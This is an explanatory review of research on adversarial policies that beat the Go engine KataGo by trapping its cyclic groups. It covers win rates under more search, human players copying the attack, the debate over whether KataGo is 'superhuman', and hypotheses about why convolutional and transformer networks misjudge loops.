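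An interval contains the true win rates compatible with the result. For example, if the adversary's true win rate at ten million visits were 57.5%, it would win 36 or more games out of 50 only 2.5% of the time. The interval is about 26 percentage points wide with 50 games and about two points wide with a thousand games at 4,096 visits.

The intervals for 4,096 visits and a million visits do not overlap, so the fall in the attack's win rate from 97% to 82% is almost certainly real. The further fall to 72% might be chance, because it is a difference of five games out of 50. The patched victim did slightly better than the unpatched one at 4,096 visits, but chance could only just explain that gap too.

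The two highest settings also used more search threads. KataGo normally played with one thread, which runs one playout at a time, but Wang and colleagues used 10 threads for a million visits and 1,024 for ten million because the games would otherwise have taken too long. With many threads, KataGo starts new playouts before earlier ones have returned their results, so it wastes some of them on moves that a single-threaded search would already have dropped. More threads therefore tend to weaken an engine at a fixed number of visits, although they let it fit more visits into the same time. The victim won 14 of its 50 games at ten million visits and might have won more with one thread, but the researchers did not test this.

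At a million visits, the adversary won 41 of 50 games (82%) and threw away a winning position in five of its nine losses. It therefore reached a winning position in 46 games, or 92%.

Odd play alone does not produce win rates like these. Wang and colleagues also tested the 2022 network against simple programs that played random moves, kept to the edge of the board, placed stones in a spiral or mirrored the opponent's moves. The edge program did best, winning 45% of its games as White against the unpatched network without search, mostly thanks to komi. None of the programs did well once the network searched with four visits, or against the patched network even without search.

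### Why the paper's headline figures changed

The paper went through four versions, and the first three reported different headline win rates. The first version covered only the passing attack. It reported that the adversary won 999 of 1,000 games against the 2022 network without search, and 54% of games when the network used 64 visits and the adversary used 4,096.

For the second version, the researchers retested the same passing adversary with settings closer to those of real matches, and it did much worse. In the first tests, the adversary won 80% of games when it used 200 visits and the victim used 32. In the new tests, it won only 15% against a victim using 8 visits. KataGo's network had not changed, so the different settings probably explain most of the drop.

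The second version also introduced the cyclic adversary, with a headline win rate of 77% against KataGo at a superhuman level of search. The third version raised this to 97%. According to the paper's change log, the researchers had switched to a stronger cyclic adversary, trained against victims with more visits. Both versions tested the attack on the 2022 network, so the increase reflects a stronger attack rather than a weaker KataGo.

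The fourth version kept the 97% figure and added experiments on KataGo's response to the attack. Its discussion of search also gives a win rate of 76.7% without identifying the games. That number is probably left over from the earlier adversary. The title also changed across versions, from beating "professional-level" Go AIs to beating "superhuman" ones.

### How much does a doubling of search help?

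Converting the win rates to Elo points lets us compare them with what search normally does for KataGo. The attacker's 97.3% win rate against 4,096 visits corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, and its 72% win rate against ten million visits to a lead of about 160. The victim therefore gained about 460 points from roughly eleven doublings of search, or about 41 per doubling. Allowing for the uncertainty in the 50-game result, the gain was between 30 and 51 points per doubling.

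If the victim had gained even 150 Elo points per doubling of visits, the low end of the usual rule of thumb, the adversary's win rate at ten million visits would have been well under 1%.

The comparison is rough because the rule of thumb probably overstates the gain from search at millions of visits, the 1,024 threads weaken the victim somewhat, and Elo ratings do not really fit an adversary. Still, the difference is probably too large for these problems to explain all of it. Extra search helps KataGo against this adversary, but much less than it does against ordinary opponents.

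The extra search is also slow. Wang and colleagues estimate that ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as much search when it beat four top-30 professionals. The adversary used 600 visits, roughly one for every 17,000 the victim used.

### More search for the adversary

Giving the adversary more than 600 visits of search did not help it either. Wang and colleagues kept the patched victim at 4,096 visits and varied the adversary's visits, with about 150 games at each setting. The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits. Above 600, its win rate may have fallen slightly, though with 150 games a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

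They take this as a sign that the strategy does not benefit from looking further ahead. A possible reason is that the adversary's search assumes the victim does not search, so more visits only refine a plan against an opponent it isn't facing. The adversary's network had also learned from games played with 600 visits.

### Smaller boards

The adversary may fail on boards smaller than 12 by 12 because they have too little room for the trap. Too little practice could also explain it, since boards from 7 by 7 to 11 by 11 made up only 11% of its training games. But the adversary learned to win on 12-by-12 boards and not on 9-by-9 boards, even though each size made up 4% of those games, which suggests that room matters more than practice.

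A 9-by-9 board also leaves the attacker little space to build the trap unnoticed. A square of four stones, a ring around it and a wall around the ring cover at least six by six points, unless the edge of the board replaces part of the wall. That is 36 of the 81 points, compared with 36 of 361 on a full-size board.

The adversary trained with the komi values for 8-by-8 and 9-by-9 boards swapped because of a typo, so the 9-by-9 comparison is not quite fair. These results concern only this trap. The earlier passing adversary beat the 2022 network without search on every board size.

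### Replaying the deciding moves

The attack wins less often when KataGo searches more, but this does not prove that the extra search helps KataGo evaluate the trap better. Wang and colleagues point out that the adversary also predicts the victim less accurately as the victim searches more, and that a victim with a lot of search is less like the ones the adversary trained against. A victim that searches more might also build fewer rings without evaluating them any better.

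To rule out some of these explanations, the researchers gave KataGo more time to think about positions from games it had lost. Pelrine chose ten games that an older version of the adversary, with 498 million training steps, had won against a victim with 1,600 visits. From each game he picked the last position where the victim could still have won if both sides played correctly. He also looked for positions where the good and bad moves were clear, because in many positions KataGo can play a threat that forces a reply and delays the decision without changing who is winning.

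The researchers then ran KataGo's search on each position at six settings and checked which move it ranked first. They did the same with six other positions, in which the adversary could capture the ring only three moves after the victim's mistake.

| Victim's visits | Ten positions: correct move | Ten positions: unclear | Ten positions: losing move | Three-move traps: correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
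| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 of 6 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 of 6 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 of 6 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 of 6 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 of 6 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 6 |

The zeros in the first row are expected, because Pelrine chose positions that the victim had already misplayed with 1,600 visits. The improvement in the rows below is evidence that more search helps. At 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions, and in five of the six three-move traps. In the sixth trap, it still chose a losing move with a million visits but found the right one with 2.5 million.

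The sample is only ten positions, and a victim that finds a winning move must still play the following moves correctly to win. Search is also partly random. In one position, KataGo chose the right move with 50,000 visits, an unclear one with 100,000, and the right one again with 250,000.

Surprisingly, KataGo needs 50,000 visits or more to find a capture three moves away. The likely reason is again that the network gives almost every move the same high winning chance. KataGo finds the danger only when it has enough visits to explore moves that the network rates as unpromising or unnecessary.

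Wang and colleagues then ran a much harder test with the fully trained adversary. They took five positions from random games in which it had beaten a victim with a million visits, again at the victim's last chance to win, and gave KataGo one billion visits on each. KataGo chose a losing move in all five. At the speed they estimate for consumer hardware, one such move would take more than four days.

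The two tests are consistent, because the adversary in the second had trained against victims that searched far more. The five hard positions also come from games that the victim lost even with a million visits. This selection is fairly mild, because the adversary won 82% of its games at that level.

### Longer traps

The stronger adversary seems to have beaten deeper search partly by setting longer traps. To check this, the researchers counted the moves from the victim's last chance to win until the capture. They compared 25 games that the older adversary won against a victim with 1,600 visits with 25 that the final adversary won against a victim with ten million visits.

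| Games | Average moves-to-capture | Standard deviation | Shortest trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older adversary, victim with 1,600 visits | 6.36 | 2.87 | 3 |
| Final adversary, victim with 10,000,000 visits | 8.36 | 2.69 | at least 5 |

The researchers assumed that the adversary captured as quickly as possible, because in the games it sometimes delayed the capture after the ring could no longer escape. But they counted the delaying moves that the victim played, because the victim's search may have spent visits on them. They also replaced one game that contained an unusual triple ko.

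The difference of two moves is statistically significant (p = 0.014), but with 25 games in each set, its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.6 moves. A slightly longer trap can cancel out a large increase in search. If a search seriously considered three moves at every turn, looking two moves further ahead would take nine times as many visits, and if it considered ten, it would take a hundred times as many. KataGo doesn't spread its visits that evenly, so these figures are only an illustration.

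It is less clear that the adversary learned to set longer traps. The sample includes only games the adversary won, and a victim with ten million visits would escape some of the shorter traps and win those games, which would raise the average trap length in the sample. Wang and colleagues argue that this effect cannot be large, because the adversary won 76.7% of its games.

The paper's numbers suggest the effect could be fairly large. Six of the 25 traps in the first set were only three moves long, and without them the average rises from 6.4 to 7.4. If the final adversary had set the same traps as the older one and the stronger victim had escaped the shortest quarter of them, that would account for half of the difference. The victim did win about a quarter of its games at ten million visits (14 of 50).

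Pelrine's review of the training run supports the other half of the explanation, since he saw the adversary's traps get longer towards the end of training. But the adversary and the victim's search both change in this comparison, so it can't show how much each contributed. A cleaner test would match the older and the final adversary against the same victim and count moves-to-capture in every game, including the lost ones.

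### Is search a defence?

Wang and colleagues write in their main text that search "is not a practical defense against the attack", and they repeat this on their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. This seems to contradict an appendix, where they call search "a practical tool for creating more robust models and pipelines".

Two findings suggest that more search partly protects KataGo. The adversary's win rate falls as the victim searches more, and with 500,000 visits KataGo corrects most of its mistakes in the hand-picked positions. The fall in win rate is the better evidence because it comes from whole games, and the drop between 4,096 and a million visits is too big to be chance. The position tests show more directly that search improves KataGo's judgement, but they used only 16 positions, all from games against a weaker adversary. Pelrine also chose the first ten because they had clear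 answers, which may make them easier than typical positions.

The main evidence that search is not a practical defence is the adversary's 72% win rate against KataGo at ten million visits and the five positions that KataGo did not solve with a billion visits. Both samples are small. If the five positions are representative of KataGo's last chances in games it loses at a million visits, then it would fail in at least 48% of such positions with a billion visits (the lower end of the 95% interval), and might well fail in nearly all of them. The win rate is similarly uncertain, but even at the bottom of its interval, the adversary wins more than half of its games against a victim that takes an hour per move.

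The amount of computation needed makes the second conclusion more important for anyone who wants to rely on the 2022 network. Unlimited search would eventually find the right move in every position, but Wang and colleagues doubt that any realistic improvement in hardware would allow enough search to do so. Tseng and colleagues later used a standard under which an agent is robust if it can efficiently overcome its weaknesses by using more computation while it plays. The 2022 network still loses most of its games against the attack when its visits are raised from 4,096 to ten million, an increase of about 2,400 times.

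Search may be more useful against an attacker who cannot keep training. The adversary trained for 498 million steps used some traps that 500,000 visits would have exposed. The final adversary trained for less than 10% more steps, though with far more computation, and beat a victim using a million visits in 41 of 50 games. Raising the number of visits could protect an engine from a known adversary for a while, but would not guarantee protection from the next one.

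## Can people use the attack, and is KataGo still superhuman?

A strong amateur can carry out the attack without a computer. Pelrine worked out the strategy by studying the adversary's game records, then won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a bot running a customised KataGo on the Go server KGS. It was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time, and Wang and colleagues had no connection with it. The 95% interval for Pelrine's win rate is 68% to almost 100%.

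### Pelrine's games

Pelrine then played the same bot in handicap games, in which the weaker player places extra stones on the board before the first move, by convention about one for each rank of difference. He gave the bot three, five and nine stones and won every time. Wang and colleagues expect a human professional with nine extra stones to beat any opponent, human or machine, almost always. If these were ordinary handicap games, losing to a 6-dan player despite nine extra stones would put the strongest bot on KGS at about 4 kyu, the level of a decent club player.

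The head start helped the bot little in the nine-stone game. Setting up the inside group was slightly harder than usual because the bot's stones surrounded that area from the start. By move 141 Pelrine had encircled the ring, but his wall was full of defects, and the bot could easily have made a living shape inside it or captured key stones. It did neither, lost the ring, and resigned after move 227.

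Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source engine, when each used 100,000 visits. Against Leela Zero he took a risk after move 95 by trying to encircle the ring instead of playing a safer move that connected his own stones. By move 156 he had completed the encirclement. Leela Zero could still have saved itself by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it resigned at move 199. These games show that a person can win at 100,000 visits, but Wang and colleagues give no win rate for that setting.

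Unlike the adversary, which queries the victim's network at every move, Pelrine could not query it during these games. He needed only a plan that he could adapt to new positions. An attacker could therefore learn a trick on an open engine and try it on a closed one that outsiders cannot inspect.

Other players have used the cyclic attack to beat KataGo and four other engines, and David Wu has confirmed the weakness.

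In February 2023, the Financial Times reported that a human had "comprehensively defeated" a top-ranked Go program. Choi, in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, dates the report to 18 February and presents the match as the first human win over a Go AI since Lee Sedol took a game from AlphaGo in 2016. That can be true only of engines at full strength, because in 2022 several European tournament players ranked above KataGo bots that played on KGS without search.

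Choi also ranks Pelrine second among American amateurs, probably a misreading of the Financial Times, which placed him one level below the top amateur rank. No machine gave Pelrine any moves during the games, though PC Gamer joked in *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever* that humans can win if they closely obey a machine's orders. A member of a Go players' forum wrote in the thread *Ars Technica article about go* that the machine-learning conference ICLR had rejected the paper on the attack. Another conference, ICML, published it later that year.

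### Later networks were harder to beat by hand

In 2024 Pelrine tried to copy the newer adversaries that the researchers had trained against later KataGo networks. He used the cyclic attack to beat the December 2023 network twice, although it had already trained on cyclic positions for a year. The researchers' web page *Positional adversarial training* gives the dates and visit counts of both games.

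| Victim | Visits | Date of the win | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 network | 512 | 19 May 2024 | more than 20 |
| December 2023 network | 4,096 | 4 July 2024 | 3 |

To win at 512 visits, Pelrine had to do more than build the ring and surround it, because in failed attempts KataGo responded to the danger in time. He therefore set up a decisive threat at move 277 that would cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring and also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo let him capture the tail. It could still have saved the ring by capturing part of the inside group, and it would have kept a considerable lead, but it played elsewhere at move 280. Pelrine then filled another liberty, and KataGo could no longer save the ring. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo also misplays the critical position with 4,096 visits.

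For the win at 4,096 visits, Pelrine copied a newer adversary that builds larger rings. He made sure that the groups around his ring had many liberties, so that KataGo could not easily escape by capturing one of them. At move 142, KataGo made an eye for the ring. This was odd because points were still available elsewhere, and it may mean that KataGo rated the ring as being in some danger. Its last chance came at move 232, when an attack on Pelrine's top left group could have produced a seki there and given KataGo unlimited time to capture one of the other surrounding groups.

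One win in more than 20 attempts is a much weaker result than 14 wins in 15 games. The second attack went better, but three attempts are too few to show how often it would work. Pelrine has published no win against the May 2024 network, even though the adversary he copied for the win at 4,096 visits had trained against it. He chose the older network to compare the difficulty of the two attacks. Tseng and colleagues also report two other wins by hand. In March 2024 Pelrine used a different trick, called the gift attack, to beat the December 2023 network playing without search. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, which revives a dead group. He failed to repeat the win at 256 and 512 visits. The other win, at 65,536 visits, was a cyclic attack on an experimental engine the researchers had built with a transformer network, and he found it the easiest of the set.

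### The adversary loses to novices

The program Pelrine learned the attack from is a very weak Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, played it by hand and won both published games, by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. Wang and colleagues then let the public play against it on KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu.

Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan. GNU Go, an old program without a neural network, plays at 10 to 11 kyu on KGS, so it should be able to give the adversary about six handicap stones.

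The test slightly handicapped the adversary, because its search still predicted the moves of the 2022 network without search, although its opponents were human. Wang and colleagues doubt that a correct model of each person would have helped much, because the adversary does poorly even against KataGo networks it did not train on, but nobody has tested this. The trap is also unlikely to work on a novice, who can defeat it by simply capturing the inside group.

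The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong human players in ordinary games, and human novices beat the adversary. These results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, meaning that A can usually beat B and B can usually beat C without A usually beating C.

Elo ratings cannot describe these results, because the adversary beats KataGo but loses to a beginner. By Tseng and colleagues' figures, the 2022 network with 4,096 visits is rated about 5,120, on a scale where the best human had 3,845. The adversary wins 97.3% of its games against that network, which would put its own rating about 620 points higher, at 5,740. A player with that rating should lose to the world's best human about once in 56,000 games.

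Non-transitive loops are common among weak players, who have many different weaknesses. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against relying on this pattern, because one member of the loop is far stronger than any human. But another member plays at beginner level, so the result does not show that loops are common among strong players.

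### How strong is KataGo in ordinary play?

No one has played a long match between the 2022 network and top professionals. Wang and colleagues instead estimated its strength through a chain of comparisons, starting from the top human rating on goratings.org in 2022.

| Player | Reason for the estimate | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | rating on goratings.org | 3,845 |
| ELF OpenGo, early version, 80,000 visits | won 20 of 20 games against four top-30 professionals | 4,245 |
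| ELF OpenGo, final version, 80,000 visits | about 150 points stronger | 4,395 |
| KataGo's best 2019 network, 80,000 visits | slightly stronger than ELF at 1,600 visits | 4,395 |
| The same network, 1,600 visits | about 834 points weaker with less search | 3,561 |
| 2022 network, no search | won 27 of 3,200 games against it, a gap of 823 points | 2,738 |

Without search, the network is rated 2,738, the level of a weak professional. Search raises its estimated rating to 3,063 with eight playouts a move, which is within the world's top 500, and to 4,500 with 512. By the same calculation, it becomes superhuman at about 128 playouts.

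Almost every comparison in this chain is between two programs, so the chain's connection to human strength depends on ELF OpenGo's 20 games against humans. Wang and colleagues assumed that ELF would win at least 90% of its games against the best human. They acknowledge that winning all 20 games only supports a lower bound of 83% on its win rate, and that its opponents ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. Using 83% would lower every later rating by about 120 points.

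The chain also assumes that Elo differences add up, which can fail badly, as it does with the adversary. The assumption is safer between engines that all learned by self-play and play ordinary Go, but it could still be wrong. The step from 1,600 to 80,000 visits also relies on extrapolation.

These errors matter most near the threshold. Interpolating between the ratings at 8 and 512 playouts gives about 4,020 at 128 playouts, only 175 points above the best human, so the true threshold could easily be two or three times higher. At 4,096 visits the margin is nearly 1,300 points, so the best human could expect to win half the games only if the chain were wrong by that much.

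Results on KGS support the estimate. A slightly older KataGo network, playing without search, reached ranks 31 to 35 there, among players who were in the European top 100. KGS rankings are imperfect because people concentrate less online and some may use an engine to cheat.

The other check comes from professionals' games against the researchers' transformer engine, which Tseng and colleagues estimated by similar methods to be about as strong as the best humans. It won one game against Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, and split two with Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional. Three games are too few to measure its strength precisely, but these results would have been surprising if the estimate were far too high.

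Tseng and colleagues estimated ratings of 3,951 and 3,967 for the December 2023 and May 2024 networks at only 64 visits. The highest human rating ever recorded on goratings.org was 3,877 when they checked in May 2024.

### Does "superhuman" mean unbeatable?

After Pelrine's wins, some commentators argued online that superhuman Go programs did not exist yet. They reasoned that a program is superhuman only if no human can beat it consistently, and that strong humans could now beat the best programs consistently.

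The second premise was well supported in early 2023, when Pelrine had won 14 of 15 games and others had repeated the attack. The support is much weaker for the December 2023 network. Pelrine has published three wins against it. The network played one of those games without search, and the other two wins took him more than 20 attempts in total, which is not consistent success.

The dispute is mostly about the first premise. People who call KataGo superhuman point out that it beats every human who plays ordinary Go. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals used it to analyse their games, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their program did. On this view, Pelrine's wins are partly due to the program that found the attack.

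The critics answer that preparation is part of the game. Chess players study their opponents with engines before a match, and they still get the credit when they win. Pelrine also could not memorise a winning sequence, because KataGo's replies differ from game to game. He had to understand the trap well enough to build it in new positions.

A better objection is that the contest was unequal, because an attacker can study KataGo's fixed network for as long as they like. Someone who could play a million games against a frozen copy of a human champion might well find a trick that worked on the champion too. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about KGS, where people can play a bot repeatedly and adjust while it stays the same.

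This objection explains why a weakness could be found, but it does not excuse KataGo's mistake on the board. Tseng and colleagues propose a test that avoids comparing how well humans and programs hold up when opponents study them. They call a program human-robust if its worst performance is better than ordinary human performance. In the test, a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game may hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person would consistently and deliberately turn a loss into a win.

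KataGo fails the test even when the person is an amateur, because an amateur would capture the inside group. However, the test gives the person one advantage, since being asked to take over at a particular move hints that the move matters, and KataGo gets no such hint.

The two sides are therefore measuring different kinds of strength. Average-case strength is how well KataGo does against the opponents it normally meets, and there is good evidence that it surpasses humans by this measure. Worst-case strength is how well it does against the opponent most able to beat it. Wang and colleagues use "superhuman" to describe average-case strength, and they found that being superhuman in this sense did not make KataGo strong in the worst case.

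### What a win rate says about exploitability

Exploitability, which Timbers and colleagues tried to measure for AlphaZero, turns the worst case into a number. As a formula:

```
exploitability(V) = max over A of u(A, V) − v*
```

Here V is the player being evaluated, A is any possible opponent, u(A, V) is A's chance of beating V, and v* is the value of the game under perfect play. If each side plays Black half of the time and draws are impossible, v* is 0.5. A perfect player has an exploitability of 0, and a player who always loses to the right opponent has an exploitability of 0.5.

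Any opponent's true win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability. The original adversary won 97.3% of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, which implies an exploitability of at least about 0.47, or 0.46 at the lower end of the confidence interval. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, which implies at least 0.43, but only 0.18 at the lower end. A low win rate doesn't give an upper bound, because a better attacker may exist that nobody has trained.

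Exploitability does not settle whether KataGo is superhuman, because humans are highly exploitable too. If the strength estimates are right, KataGo at 4,096 visits would beat the best human in more than 99.9% of games, so the best human's exploitability is at least 0.499. The lower bounds for KataGo and the best human are both close to the maximum, and comparing lower bounds does not show which player is more exploitable.

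The clearer difference is the skill the opponent needs. KataGo beats the best human by playing better Go, whereas the adversary beats KataGo while playing at 17 kyu. A human champion might also have a weakness that a beginner could exploit, but finding it by the same method would take about a million games against a champion who never learned from them.

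## Why does KataGo misjudge a cyclic group?

Nobody has proved why KataGo misjudges cyclic groups. The leading explanation is from David Wu, KataGo's creator, who suspects that the network counts a cyclic group's liberties several times over and therefore rates a doomed group as very safe. Later experiments fit parts of this explanation, but the same weakness also appeared in an engine with a very different kind of network.

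### Counting liberties round a loop

Wu proposed his hypothesis in early 2023 in comments on the forum post that argued there were probably no superhuman Go programs. The layers of KataGo's convolutional network combine neighbouring points, so information from the far side of the board arrives through dozens of small steps. Wu compares this to a game of telephone.

A network like this can count a group's liberties by passing subtotals from stone to stone. In Wu's example, a stone receives a subtotal of three from its east neighbour, adds one liberty of its own and passes four to the west. Other subtotals travel east in the same way. Written as a rule, with every value on the right taken from the previous round:

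```
from_left(i)  = liberties(i − 1) + from_left(i − 1)
from_right(i) = liberties(i + 1) + from_right(i + 1)
total(i)      = from_left(i) + liberties(i) + from_right(i)
```

This example is made up and does not come from KataGo's network. It has eight connected stones, numbered 1 to 8. Stones 3 and 6 each touch one liberty, so the group has two. All subtotals start at zero, and the rule runs for 40 rounds, one for each block of the 2022 network. The table shows the total at stone 1 when the stones form a line and when stone 8 is joined to stone 1 to form a ring.

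| Rounds | Total in the line | Total in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 2 | 8 |
| 24 | 2 | 12 |
| 40 | 2 | 20 |

In the line, subtotals stop at the ends, so the rule counts each liberty once and the total settles at two. The ring has no ends, so a subtotal keeps circling and adds the same two liberties again every eight rounds. After 40 rounds, the rule has counted both liberties five times in each direction, for a total of twenty.

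The ring's total is correct after four rounds, but the rule has no way to stop there, and a larger ring would need more rounds. To count a ring's liberties correctly, a network would have to track where each liberty came from or which part of the ring a subtotal had already covered. Wu expects this to use more of the network's capacity and to be harder to learn.

Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because they appear in almost every game and a few network layers are enough to cover the whole shape. Large rings that are not already safe for some other reason are rare. Wu guesses that they occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, and says that a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years and usually makes the news among Go commentators. Training therefore does very little to correct a counting rule that fails only on these rings.

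Wu was more than 70% confident in the broad idea of this account, that a convolutional network had too few rings in its training data to learn the correct rule. He allowed that the details might be wrong.

His best evidence came from editing positions. In many positions that KataGo misjudged, breaking the loop removed the mistake, even if the inside group remained surrounded. He could do this with a crosscut, where two black stones touch only diagonally and two white stones cross between them. Black's wall still surrounds the white group, but it is no longer a connected loop. Whether the ring's liberties were mostly outside it or shared with the inside group made no difference.

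The forum poster doubted that miscounting could fully explain the error, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, because KataGo solves those problems when there is no large loop and fails when there is one.

KataGo's inputs pose a harder problem for the hypothesis. The network receives an exact marker for groups with one, two or three liberties, so it would not need to count the toy ring's liberties. Yet in real games the victim's estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when few liberties remain. This may be because a low count does not show whether a group is in danger, since a group whose only two liberties are separate eyes is safe. The network still has to work out whether the ring has eyes, and information about eyes could travel round the loop just as information about liberties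 could. Wu's comments concentrate on liberties, so this extension is speculative.

### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the mistake in the network's activations, the numbers each layer produces while processing a position. They made pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones, so that the loop is closed in one and open in the other. They chose the changes to keep almost everything else the same, including which groups live, who is ahead and the best move. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions in a pair very differently.

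In addition to three pairs of this kind, the researchers made a control pair in which the loop was broken in both positions. The last column shows how two channels in layer 26, which they label M4 and K15, responded to the change within each pair.

| Source of the position | Change | State of the ring | Channels M4 and K15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by hand | two adjacent stones swap colours | doomed | large difference |
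| Game between a researcher and KataGo | one stone changes colour | doomed | large difference |
| Adapted from one of the adversary's games | one stone moves by one point | safe | fainter difference |
| Control, adapted from the same game | the latest move shifts | already broken in both | nothing unusual |

In the first two pairs, the difference in these channels covered the whole board, not only the area around the changed stones. The control pair shows that moving just any stone does not produce this effect.

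The researchers also compared the 2022 network with four earlier and four later versions on a single closed-loop position. The last two versions had trained on cyclic positions, so differences that appeared only in those two probably came from that training. Up to about layer 11, all the versions behaved much alike. The newest then began to diverge from the 2022 network, and the gap became large around layers 21 and 22. With activations averaged within each channel, both versions trained on cyclic positions diverged from the others at about layer 21. At layer 26, the newest version differed from the 2022 network mainly in the same two channels that responded to breaking the loop.

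This timing fits Wu's hypothesis. The study numbers the layers from 1 to 41, one for the input and one for each of the 40 blocks, and most blocks contain two convolutions. By layer 21, information can have travelled about forty steps, enough to go twice round a ring of twenty stones. But any explanation in which the network must first process a whole large group would also place the trouble in the middle layers or later.

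Wang and colleagues caution that the two channels may not be the root cause, because the versions of the network already diverge before layer 26. The channels could just carry the result of an earlier mistake, such as a false signal that a large group is safe. If the network rates one position as won and an almost identical one as lost, its activations must differ somewhere, so finding where they differ does not reveal which calculation went wrong.

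Researchers could get stronger evidence by copying the values of M4 and K15 from the open-loop position into the closed-loop one and checking whether the network's evaluation changes. If it does, the channels are at least part of how the loop affects the evaluation. To test the miscounting hypothesis, researchers would also have to find a quantity that grows with each trip round the loop. Wang and colleagues suggest layer 26 as a place for targeted interventions but report none.

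### Other convolutional engines

Other Go engines have this weakness too. Wang and colleagues played the original adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without training it further. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 12%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 8%).

Both engines played with their final networks, with up to 40,000 visits per move for Leela Zero and 80,000 playouts for ELF. At these settings, each won most of its games against the 2022 KataGo network with 128 visits, roughly the point where that network becomes superhuman. An ordinary player of the adversary's strength, about 17 kyu, would have almost no chance of winning even one game.

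The win rates are still far below the 97.3% that the adversary achieved against KataGo, and one reader in the forum discussion took this as a sign that the problem was mainly KataGo's. But the adversary was at a disadvantage because it had trained only against KataGo, and its search kept predicting KataGo's moves while a different engine replied. Engines that play differently may also build fewer rings.

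Wu ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero's method, on test positions, and all three badly misjudged the cyclic groups. Pelrine's win over Leela Zero by hand is similar evidence.

Like KataGo, these engines use a convolutional network and train by self-play, so testing more engines of the same type cannot show which of the two causes the misjudgment.

### An engine without convolution

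Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go engine around a vision transformer, a type of network developed for images. The network divides the board into patches of two by two points, and in every layer each patch can draw information from every other patch, so information from the far side of a ring does not have to travel round it stone by stone.

The new network kept KataGo's inputs and outputs and was trained on its own self-play games. Training began with a 4-layer version and moved on to 8 and then 16 layers, taking an estimated 563 V100 GPU-days in total. The network's estimated rating was 3,863 at 32,768 visits, just below the highest human rating on record, and 3,974 at 65,536 visits. The engine also played 1,000 ranked games on the Go server KGS, using 65,536 visits and 64 search threads, and reached ninth place. Few top professionals play on KGS, so its two wins in three games against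 professionals are better evidence of its strength.

The original adversary, which had never played this engine, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. A version fine-tuned for 409 V100 GPU-days won 78% of its games against the engine at 65,536 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but its games tended to have crowded boards and small inside groups.

The researchers' web page *Vision transformer* describes one of these games. The adversary began claiming the centre at move 17, and the engine completed its ring at move 248. At move 255 the engine captured the inside group, which normally saves the ring. The adversary then played back into the empty space and built a second inside group. The ring was lost by move 283 and captured at move 335.

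For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with nearly the same recipe. It was about as strong as their 8-layer transformer and was also highly vulnerable to the adversary they had trained against a 16-layer transformer. Both types of network became vulnerable early in training, and they lost more often to the original adversary as they grew stronger. The convolutional network did so at a lower playing strength, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust.

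With only 16 layers, the transformer might have been too shallow to analyse a whole board, so the researchers tested smaller ones, where a shallow network should have less difficulty. The adversary still won on 13-by-13 boards, and Tseng and colleagues constructed an 11-by-11 position with a closed loop in which Black is winning but the engine strongly favours White. They had the engine evaluate this position ten times with 512 visits, then changed one stone to break the loop and evaluated it again.

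| 11-by-11 position | Visits | Engine's average estimate of White's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Loop closed | 512 | 79.9% |
| Loop broken by one stone | 512 | 1.7% |
| Loop closed | 2,048 | 6.5% |

Quadrupling the search nearly removed the mistake, so this position is much easier than the traps the adversary sets on a full board. But the position shows that the loop itself causes the engine trouble, even when the whole shape is small. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

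"Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?" concludes that convolution is not the cause of the weakness. Its experiment shows that an engine can have the weakness without convolution, but not that Wu is wrong about how KataGo's own network makes the mistake. KataGo might miscount liberties round a loop while the transformer makes a similar mistake in a different way. A transformer could also learn to pass subtotals between neighbouring patches, since nothing forces it to use its long-range connections. Wu said in 2023 that he did not know whether a transformer would have less of a problem.

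The choice of network may still affect how bad the problem is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) compared a ten-block convolutional network with one in which three of the ten blocks were transformer blocks. The original adversary played each network 30 times from each of 24 positions containing cyclic groups, taken from the adversary's published games. It beat the convolutional network in 70.4% of the 720 games and the mixed network in 23.9%.

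That is a large improvement, but the adversary had not trained against either network. The original adversary won only 2.5% of games against Tseng and colleagues' transformer at 512 visits, but after fine-tuning, the attack worked at far higher visit counts. The mixed network may be similarly vulnerable to an adversary trained against it.

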